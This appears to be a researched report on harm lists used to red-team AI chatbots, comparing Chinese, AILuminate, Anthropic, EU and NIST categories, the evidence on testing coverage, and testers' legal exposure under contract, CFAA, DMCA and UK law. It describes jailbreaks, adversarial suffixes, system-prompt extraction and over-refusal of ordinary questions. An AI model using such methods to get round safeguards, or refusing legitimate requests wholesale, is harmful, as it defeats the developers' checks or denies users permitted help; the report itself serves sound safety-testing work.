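The Chinese documents also include a test for excessive caution, which the other lists in the table do not. The provider writes a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, customs, gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300 of these. Another bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. AILuminate has no equivalent check for excessive caution, so a chatbot that refused every request would break none of its rules.

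The legal force of these figures is not entirely clear. The 2024 document made the list of risks "normative" but only recommended the size of the question bank, and failing to follow a recommendation did not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard moved both the list and the question-bank sizes into appendices "for Reference", but its main text still requires a 90% pass rate against the 31 risks. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* classes the whole standard as "Recommended".

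Providers still have a strong practical reason to follow it. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the 2024 document set the standard for a security assessment that China's generative AI rules already required. Providers submit the assessment report when they file their service with the authorities. If a provider did the assessment itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility must sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the person in charge of safety assessment.

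The 2024 document also made outside testing difficult. It told providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day. A tester working through a harm list could reach either limit in minutes. The 2025 standard keeps the principle but lets the provider set the number.

### One story under three lists

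Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a short story. In the story, a character persuades an unhappy friend that hurting herself will bring relief, and at the end the friend is calm and everyone admires her. The story gives no method and never addresses the reader.

AILuminate does not allow a chatbot to encourage self-harm, but it allows a character in a story to say things that the chatbot could not say in conversation. The paper's example is a scene in which one bank robber urges another to go through with a robbery.

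The same story probably breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic forbids using its products to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm", and an ending in which self-harm earns admiration seems to glamorise it. The policy has no exception for fiction here, although it has one for impersonating real people. It does not define "glamorize", so Anthropic's staff might be more lenient towards a serious novelist. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

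Under the European Code, the story falls outside the four named risks. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and this story is for one reader. A developer could still decide that such stories threaten public mental health on a large enough scale to be a systemic risk. The Code's incident rules cover individual cases more directly. If a model's involvement led to someone's death, the developer must normally report it to the EU's AI Office within ten days of learning that the model was involved.

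The lists differ on fiction, the portrayal of self-harm, and scale, and they can also differ on intention. If a chatbot tells a stressed user to take up smoking, the answer passes under AILuminate's self-harm rule, which exempts activities whose purpose is not self-harm and gives smoking as an example. The Chinese lists include "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" with no such exemption, so a strict assessor could fail it. An answer that directly urges a user to hurt themselves fails under AILuminate and almost certainly under the Chinese lists, and it matches NIST's description of harmful content.

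The lists also differ in whose behaviour they cover. AILuminate's raters assess the model's response and use the prompt only as context. Anthropic's policy applies to the user, and its examples of a violation include "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm. If a tester asks for methods and the model refuses, the model passes the AILuminate test, but the tester may have broken the usage policy. A report that a model "produced self-harm content" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the list and quotes the rule.

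### Where US official guidance stands

US guidance on harm categories for generative AI grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. NIST already had a general, voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The order directed NIST to write a companion for generative AI and guidelines for red teaming. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government.

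NIST released a draft of the companion in April 2024. The final version followed on 26 July, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) reports. Its twelve risks are:

1. Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
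3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenisation
7. Human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it
8. Information integrity, which includes disinformation
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including CSAM
12. Value chain and component integration

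NIST limited the profile to risks that had evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This helps explain why the profile has no category like the European Code's "loss of control". Some of the evidence is now old. For example, NIST cited research on models available in 2024 or earlier, which gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered.

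The profile would help a tester choose topics but would be much less useful for scoring answers. For example, NIST mentions "recommendations to carry out self-harm" under dangerous content but does not explain how to treat fiction, neutral information or eating disorders. Organisations can adapt the profile to their own needs, so a testing team has to write those boundaries itself.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting requirement and the presidential instruction behind NIST's work, but it did not withdraw the profile. The profile had always been voluntary, so the loss of its mandate did not change developers' legal duties on the twelve risks.

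The government's priorities changed more than the text of NIST's generative AI profile did. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's general risk framework. Applying the same policy to the profile would affect at least three of its twelve categories: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

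The 2024 profile remains the main federal list. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, refers readers to it for current guidance in *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*. NIST's newer publications cover other subjects. *NIST AI 600-1*, an ai-era.pages.dev reference page about the profile, lists among them a January 2026 outline of security controls for predictive AI and a March 2026 report on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release. It also reports that NIST had not announced a companion profile for AI agents.

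Developers can also take part in voluntary testing under a 2026 federal framework. But a US tester who needs a precise rule on what counts as defamation or encouragement of self-harm still has to take one from a list such as AILuminate or write a new one.

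## Does a specified list help testers find more harms?

A harm list probably helps testers find harms in categories they would otherwise neglect. The case for this rests mostly on arithmetic, since nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the number of harms found by human testers with a list and by those without one. Existing studies show that instructions strongly affect where testers look, but are much less clear on whether a list makes a single attempt more likely to succeed.

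### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer in one attempt out of 200. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce the harm at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/200)^n. The table shows this chance for three values of n, along with the chances for a more common harm and a rarer one.

| Attempts in the category | Harm appears 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 200 | 1 time in 2,000 |
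|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 600 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

Suppose a team has 600 attempts to spend on 12 categories. Without guidance, the testers might spend 490 on the category that interests them most and 10 on each of the other eleven. An even split gives every category 50 attempts, which raises the chance of finding a harm that appears once in 200 attempts in a neglected category from 5% to 22%. If each category contains one such harm, testers find an average of 2.7 of the 12 with the even split and about 1.5 with the uneven split.

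The even split does better because the tenth attempt in a category is more likely to reveal something new than the four-hundredth. But it also lowers the chance of finding the harm in the favourite category from 91% to 22%. A team that cares far more about biological weapons than about defamation should therefore not divide its attempts equally.

A list also doesn't remove the need for many attempts. With 50 attempts per category, the team misses a one-in-200 harm almost four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of finding such a harm in any given category, it would need about 600 attempts per category, or 7,200 in total.

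Real attempts are not fully independent. A skilled tester learns from a near miss, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed, while 50 slight variations on one prompt may reveal little more than a single attempt. The figures are best read as a guide to how thinly a team can spread its attempts before the results mean little.

### Where testers spend their effort

The largest early exercise with a fixed list took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a law. They earned points for succeeding, and the top three each won a graphics processor worth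 $4,500.

Testers spread their effort unevenly across the list. The organisers' initial data, published as *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations, or about 832 per challenge on average. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350, while a challenge on "overcorrection", in which a model treats a minority group differently from the majority in an attempt to avoid bias, attracted 191. The five most popular challenges took 44% of the conversations and the five least popular took 11%.

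If participants divided those 191 conversations equally among the eight models, each model got about 24. That gives an 11% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 200 conversations with a given model, compared with 77% for the credit card challenge. Overcorrection might have received even less attention without the list, but DEF CON had no comparison group to test this. Organisers get the full benefit of a list only if they assign its categories to testers as well as name them.

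In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google describe a method in which software writes separate instructions for each test. The instructions specify a rule that the tester should try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or looking for entertainment. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, they also specify a demographic group. The tester chooses the topic. In January 2024, 225 testers used this method in 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models.

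The researchers compared a sample of these conversations with samples from DEF CON and from an earlier Anthropic exercise that gave testers open-ended instructions. They also included a sample of ordinary conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Software then sorted all the conversations into 20 themes by similarity of content. The table shows the number of conversations in five of the themes.

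| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Medical and wellness | 139 | 147 | 564 | 124 |
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Personal and financial data | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| All 20 themes | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

STAR's testers focused on the topics their instructions assigned. Bias was their most common theme, while personal and financial data, a prominent theme at DEF CON, was almost absent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than structured ones. The counts are consistent with that, but they do not show that structure broadens coverage. The three largest themes account for 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

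The comparison has other weaknesses. DEF CON had its own list of 21 challenges, so it is a poor example of open-ended testing. The exercises also used different models and different people. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets and did not run a controlled experiment.

STAR is more convincing about coverage within the area it targeted. The software assigned combinations of race and gender at random, so the testers covered most combinations about equally and the researchers could check how race and gender interact. They found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. Testers who chose their own targets would probably have produced too few conversations about each combination to reveal this.

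A list can also show which harms a field as a whole has neglected. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) onto a set of risk categories. Most categories have at least one benchmark focused on them, but this overstates the coverage. In one category, all nine benchmarks run the agent in an artificial environment with limited tools, and only two measure safety and usefulness together. None of the 40 checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space, a gap that counting the categories with a benchmark would not reveal.

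### Whether instructions make each attempt more successful

A list could also raise the chance that an individual attempt succeeds by focusing the tester's efforts, or lower it by confining the tester to requests that the model has learned to refuse. The best evidence comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026). They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on human testers and 190 that were automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define a harmful answer.

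The researchers then ran an experiment in which an AI model played the tester. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. The least detailed version might name only "physical harm", the next a type of physical harm, and the most detailed a specific dangerous request. The AI tester used each of the resulting 45 sets for 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in total. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

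More detailed instructions did not reliably raise the success rate, which was 18.3% at the least detailed level, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% at the most detailed. For physical harm, the rate fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as detail increased, partly because one heavily guarded model refused far more often when the request was specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. The researchers set the level of detail and changed little else, so this part of the study is a true experiment.

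They also found that instructions with worked examples had a higher success rate than instructions without them, 21.7% against 14.4%. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower one, 15.1% against 18.7%. If definitions caused the lower rate, that would count against harm lists, since definitions are a large part of what a list provides. But the definitions may have had no effect. The researchers did not add or remove them, but compared five original texts, some with definitions and some without, that also differed in many other ways.

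Even if definitions did reduce the success rate, the effect would be small next to the benefit of spreading attempts more evenly. If they reduced it by the same proportion for a one-in-200 harm, the chance of finding that harm in 50 attempts would fall from 22% to 18%, still far above the 5% chance from 10 attempts. If examples raise the success rate by as much as the study suggests, the chance becomes 31%. A team that writes a list should therefore probably include examples, and should not drop its definitions because of this study, since raters need them.

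The experiment could not test the main argument for a list. Every set of instructions named one kind of harm and produced the same number of attacks, so the AI tester had no opportunity to neglect a category. Human testers get bored, compete for prizes and return to subjects they know. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

Exercises with human testers have not filled this gap. In October 2024, a US government partner and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public AI testing, ran an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), two teams tested four organisations' products against six risk categories from NIST's profile for generative AI, then assessed how useful the categories were. The paper does not report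 the teams' assessment.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards in two days, and that the government never published the results. The testers were not typical, because the organisers had picked them from the highest scorers in an earlier public exercise with 457 participants. No group worked without the list, so there is no way to tell how much of the testers' success came from the list and how much from their skill.

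A proper comparison would not be difficult to design. An organiser could randomly assign testers to work with or without a list and give both groups the same model and amount of time. Judges who did not know which group a conversation came from would then count the distinct harms. They would need to include harms outside the list, or the group with the list would have an unfair advantage.

### Agreement on what counts as a harm

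A harm counts as found only if someone other than the tester agrees that the answer was harmful. In the STAR study, two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained why. When their ratings differed by at least two points, a third rater read both explanations and gave another judgment.

Weidinger and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random rating. Their raters scored 0.50, so they disagreed half as much as expected by chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions, although agreement about offensive content usually falls short of that. The study had no group of raters without written rules, so it cannot show how much the rules helped.

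Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the rules. Raters differed over whether a story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rules, a point on which AILuminate and Anthropic's usage policy also differ. They also disagreed about conversations in which the model behaved well until the tester eventually pushed it into a harmful answer, which some raters blamed on the tester. A list could settle each question in one sentence.

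Other disagreements are harder to resolve by rewriting a rule. When a conversation targeted a particular group, raters from that group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer could get a lower failure rate by choosing different raters, without changing the rule.

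Precise instructions do not remove all doubt about whether a chatbot has broken its rules. In one of three scenarios in a NIST (2025) pilot, people tried to make a chatbot reveal the ending of a television series, a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information. The chatbot failed if it revealed a spoiler or withheld information that was not a spoiler. In 111 of 741 judgments (15%) across the three scenarios, raters could not decide whether a chatbot had broken its rules.

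Categories also help an organiser recruit the right people. In the STAR study, medical professionals rated conversations about health, and professional fact-checkers rated those about matters of public debate. Someone who plans a test only for "harmful answers" has no obvious reason to recruit either group. The researchers warn that detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their knowledge, and suggest offering the instructions as a starting point.

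A shared list makes it easier to compare tests, but only if the tests are otherwise similar. At DEF CON all eight organisations faced the same 21 challenges. The results were still hard to compare because some organisations had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete systems with extra layers of protection, according to the part of the organisers' final report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The conference's 2024 event was more procedural and was meant to imitate a realistic evaluation, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024).

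### Why a better test may report more harm

If a list works, testers should report more harmful answers. Someone who sees only the count may conclude that the model has become more dangerous. The Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against the sexual exploitation of children online, warns against this conclusion in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), because a higher count may instead reflect wider testing, better detection or new kinds of attack.

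A count of harmful outputs is almost meaningless without the number of attempts. The guide gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million.

A failure rate can also mislead if the mix of tests changes. Suppose a model fails in 1% of attempts about fraud and 10% of attempts about eating disorders. In the first year, testers make 590 attempts about fraud and 10 about eating disorders, and can expect about 7 failures, a rate of 1.2%. They have a 35% chance of seeing no failures about eating disorders. The next year they follow a list and make 300 attempts in each category. They can now expect 33 failures, a rate of 5.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Reporting a separate rate for each category would avoid the confusion, since those rates would stay at about 1% and 10%.

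According to the Technology Coalition, expert testers working by hand are better at discovering new kinds of failure, but their results usually do not show how often a model fails. Automated tests can cover far more cases and are better for measuring rates, though they may miss new kinds of attack. For example, an expert who gets a harmful answer in 30 of 100 attempts has not shown that ordinary users will get one 30% of the time.

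The coalition's members develop the products under test, so they benefit if the public reads high counts charitably. But a high count can also mean that a model is dangerous. To address this, the guide asks companies to explain what they tested, how and why, and what they changed afterwards. It advises readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support, whether the count is high or low.

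Judging developers by their harm counts would give them another reason not to look for harms. Some testers already face similar pressure not to look. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. One, who tested AI systems for outside clients, said that the people in charge had angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

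### Objections to fixed lists

The most serious objection is that a list directs testers towards harms somebody has already thought of. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, who attended DEF CON, argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023) that its fixed challenges ruled out the discovery of "unknown unknowns". Some participants told them that, for this reason, the event was not really red teaming. This criticism slightly overstates the problem, because one challenge asked for any harmful response by a method not on the organisers' handout. That challenge attracted 678 conversations, about 4% of the total.

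A list can narrow people's thinking even when they are free to look further. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked for a large social media platform, on a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four team members monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those words. This is a single account, and a list of keywords is much cruder than a list of defined harms.

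The conversations that users flagged in the STAR study also support this objection. Advice and recommendations was the largest theme in that sample, at 30%, but made up only about 1% of the STAR conversations. Some users may have been complaining about unhelpful answers. Even so, the testers spent little time on the situations that most often left users unhappy with the model. The open-ended Anthropic exercise had the same problem, so dropping the list would not have solved it.

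Critics also worry that developers will train their models to pass the test. If a developer knows only that testers will look for defamation, the obvious way to prepare is to make the model less likely to defame people, which is the purpose of the test. But if it has the exact prompts, it can train the model to handle those and little else. The DEF CON organisers released their conversations for research and suggested that developers use them as a benchmark. This helps measure progress, but a good score on prompts a developer has already seen is weak evidence of safety. Testers can publish the categories and definitions while keeping most of the prompts secret.

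Lists also favour harms that are easy to define. Friedler and colleagues argue that red teaming works well when everyone can agree that a test succeeded, as when a model reveals a credit card number, and badly for contested ideas such as fairness. The effort testers put into each challenge at DEF CON fits this argument. Ranked by effort, the credit card challenge came first and bad arithmetic second, while excusing human rights violations came seventeenth and overcorrection last. Popularity also depends on how difficult and entertaining a challenge is, so clear definitions may not be the main reason for this ranking.

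The same preference affects how testers score results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, without accounting for severity. Under such scoring, a team that wants many findings does best by collecting minor failures in easy categories. Adding severity levels to the list would reduce this incentive, but raters could also disagree about how severe a failure is.

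Some lists are too vague to use. Kennedy and colleagues describe the complaint that popular lists are too general for most tests because harm depends on local norms and values. They helped run an exercise with Singapore's government that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. A list written in Washington probably wouldn't include the insults and stereotypes that matter in each of those places, so local testers need to supply them.

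*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined recent exercises and the research literature, and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety with little substance. A developer could use a list this way, by ticking off twelve categories after a few attempts in each. The paper also criticises red teaming for lacking agreed methods and offers a set of questions to guide future exercises, so it does not recommend abandoning structure.

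The usual reply to these objections is to keep part of the testing open-ended and revise the list regularly. Open-ended testing slightly reduces the chance of finding listed harms. If the team with 600 attempts sets aside 120 for open-ended work, each of its 12 categories gets 40 attempts instead of 50, and the chance of finding a one-in-200 harm in a category falls from 22% to 18%. If some unlisted harm turns up once in every 200 open-ended attempts, the team has a 45% chance of seeing it. Harms that nobody has thought of may be much rarer than that, but the structured tests would be even less likely to reveal them.

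Testers can also record unexpected harms while they work through a list. After each scenario in its pilot, NIST asked testers whether they had produced harmful results outside the original task and, if so, what those results were. Asking this takes almost no effort, and the answers can suggest new categories. The Technology Coalition recommends that companies also monitor misuse after a product's release and add what they learn to later tests.

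Revising the list makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next. A team can reduce this problem by keeping a core set of categories and prompts unchanged and reporting the results for new ones separately. It should also publish the instructions it gave its testers. Feffer and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that nobody can interpret a success rate without those instructions. They suggest that a team worried about misuse describe the instructions in general terms, including their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples or definitions.

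## Can a tester be sued or banned for probing a model?

A developer can ban a tester for typing an adversarial prompt, and at least four developers have suspended researchers' accounts. A developer could probably also sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to prove a loss worth the legal fees. Claims under computer-misuse and copyright law are weaker, as long as the tester only enters prompts through an account they are entitled to use. Those claims become stronger if the tester returns after a ban or extracts material that the developer keeps hidden.

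| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | The developer | A contract, a breach and usually a loss that the breach caused | Damages or a court order to stop |
| CFAA, unauthorised access | The developer or a federal prosecutor | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it, that obtains information; a civil claim usually also needs a loss of at least $5,000 in a year | Damages, a court order, a fine or prison |
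| DMCA section 1201 | Anyone the violation injures; a federal prosecutor if it was wilful and for gain | Bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, without the owner's authority | Actual losses, or $200 to $2,500 per act; a fine or prison in criminal cases |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | A prosecutor | Making a computer do something in order to reach a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised | A fine or up to two years in prison |

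Suppose an academic pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses their own account to send it 2,000 prompts designed to get round its refusals. The developer has not invited the test.

### Breach of the terms of service

The academic has almost certainly broken the contract. Courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies forbid this kind of testing without permission.

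The developer's claim is weakest on proving loss. If each answer cost the developer one cent to produce, the whole test cost $20, which the subscription covered. The developer may lose far more if the academic publishes the results and customers leave, but courts are reluctant to award damages for accurate criticism. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by the social network X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. X claimed breach of contract and wanted compensation for lost advertising. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed.

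Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that LinkedIn probably could not use the CFAA to stop hiQ, a data company, from collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. But hiQ was running a business on the data, which is quite different from testing a chatbot 2,000 times.

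Some developers threaten in their terms to sue users. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warns users that if they knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You" (quoted by Longpre and colleagues). That could worry someone testing whether the system copies film stills, since a test that finds copying produces an image that may infringe copyright.

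### Unauthorised access under the CFAA

The CFAA claim depends on what "authorization" means. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either may or may not enter a particular part of a computer, whatever their motives.

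Under this test, the academic has a strong defence. The developer lets subscribers send prompts to the model and read its answers, and the academic did only that. The developer could argue that its terms withdrew permission for adversarial prompts. *Van Buren* left some room for this argument, because the Court declined to decide whether contracts and policies can limit access or only technical barriers can. But the Court also worried that a broad reading would make criminals of millions of people who break a website's rules, which is a good reason to expect the argument to fail.

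The case is harder if a prompt makes the chatbot reveal another customer's files. The academic was entitled to talk to the model but not to see those files, so a court could treat them as a part of the computer that was off limits. The academic might answer that no technical barrier blocked access to the files. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the CFAA to adversarial attacks on AI models is legally complicated.

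Returning after a ban is riskier still. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeal court held that breaking a website's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that a company did violate it by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Justice Department treats such letters the same way under its charging policy. If the developer bans the academic by name and the academic opens a new account under a colleague's name, the developer has a much stronger claim.

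A developer that sues must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and responding to an offence counts towards this, so 50 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour would be enough. However, *Van Buren* suggests that the loss must come from technological harm, such as damaged files, so a developer might not be able to count time spent reading a tester's conversations.

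### Access controls under the DMCA

Section 1201 worries testers partly because a developer can claim damages set by statute without proving its losses. If a court counted each of the academic's 2,000 prompts as a separate act of circumvention, the award would be between $400,000 and $5 million.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt specific uses from Section 1201, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Academics and industry groups supported the proposed exemption and widened it to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI. The Justice Department and members of Congress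 also wrote in favour of protecting AI research, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, but the reasoning was more favourable to testers than the outcome. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register found that Section 1201 probably did not apply to most of the techniques researchers had described, so those techniques did not need an exemption.

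Her reasoning turned on the statute's definition of an effective access control. In normal operation, such a control must make people supply information, or go through some process, before they can reach a copyrighted work. A password qualifies, because the user has to supply it. The Register then considered the barriers that researchers face on hosted systems such as ChatGPT:

- Accounts: A login system is an access control, but most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials does not circumvent it, even without permission. Opening a new account after a ban therefore falls outside Section 1201. Breaking into the login system through a back door could fall within it.
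- Rate limits: These require users to slow down, not to supply information. Adding delays between requests is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Switching between internet addresses also did not appear to bypass an effective control, though the evidence on this was thin.
- Safeguards on content: Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not require a user to apply anything to gain access, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass through them. In one study the Office cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content without any attack.

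The Register also doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents anything, because the model processes it like any other prompt and the safeguard stays intact. The closest example to traditional circumvention was an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that researchers add to a request so that the model answers it. She thought even that might not bypass safety training any more than a cleverly worded question does. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, the further training of a model on new data, because studies had shown that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards.

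The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Many chatbots are given a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the developer. NTIA argued that if the developer has trained the model not to reveal this text, a prompt that extracts it circumvents an access control. This argument is stronger for system prompts than for harmful answers, because a system prompt exists before the test and may be protected by copyright, while the model writes a harmful answer only during the test. A tester who wants to avoid violating Section 1201 should therefore be most careful about extracting system prompts.

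The Register also refused the exemption because the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption from copyright law would not stop a company from closing an account. She added that an exemption might do harm by implying that any testing it did not cover was illegal. If the research did appear to infringe copyright, she thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers.

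Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register considered AI trustworthiness important but thought legislators or another agency might be better suited to address it. She also declined NTIA's request to read the existing exemption for security research as covering biased or discriminatory outputs. That exemption requires the researcher to have acquired the device lawfully or to have the owner's permission, so even the broader reading would have given uninvited testers little protection.

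Testers can usefully cite the decision in reply to a threatening letter, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, but it is not a safe harbour. Courts do not have to follow it, and the Register repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her. Testers who break encryption or digital locks for purposes other than security may still violate Section 1201.

The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions to Section 1201. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the petition period closed on 24 August 2026, and the Office grouped the proposals into ten classes on 28 October. It is unclear from the Office's summary whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters must submit their first comments and evidence by 7 December, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Any new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October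 2030. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* creates only criminal offences, so a developer can report a tester to the police but cannot sue under the Act. Prosecutors must prove that the access was unauthorised and that the tester knew this, but they do not have to prove financial loss. Access is unauthorised if nobody entitled to control that kind of access consented to it.

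For an ordinary adversarial prompt, the tester's best argument is that the developer consented to subscribers running prompts. A prosecutor could argue that the developer consented only to uses its terms allow, and that a tester who had read a ban on unsolicited testing knew the access was unauthorised. No equivalent of *Van Buren* rules this argument out under the act, so British testers have less certainty than American ones. Retrieving another customer's data would be riskier, because in 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind.

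The act also lacks a defence for good-faith research. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to Computer Weekly. Members of the House of Lords tried to add a defence to a bill on crime and policing but withdrew their amendments, according to the CyberUp Campaign, which represents people in the security industry who want the act reformed. In February 2026 the official opposition proposed requiring the government to review the need for a defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). That month Jarvis answered that the government's own review was still going on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

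In May 2026 the government included reform of the act in its plans for a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign called this "a genuine turning point", The Record reports, but others were disappointed once they saw the proposal. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that it was "much narrower" than the legal defence that researchers had hoped for. The Record also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre would not say how many of its own staff hold chartered status. This suggests that the defence may depend on a professional qualification, which few academics who test chatbots would have.

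The defence does not appear to have become law by late 2026. If it does become law, it may not cover much AI testing, because a defence for finding "vulnerabilities" raises the same doubt as the Justice Department's policy on security flaws.

### Suspensions and deterred research

Account suspensions are the best-documented penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity and did not say how many accounts were suspended. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, which let many people who broke its rules keep their accounts.

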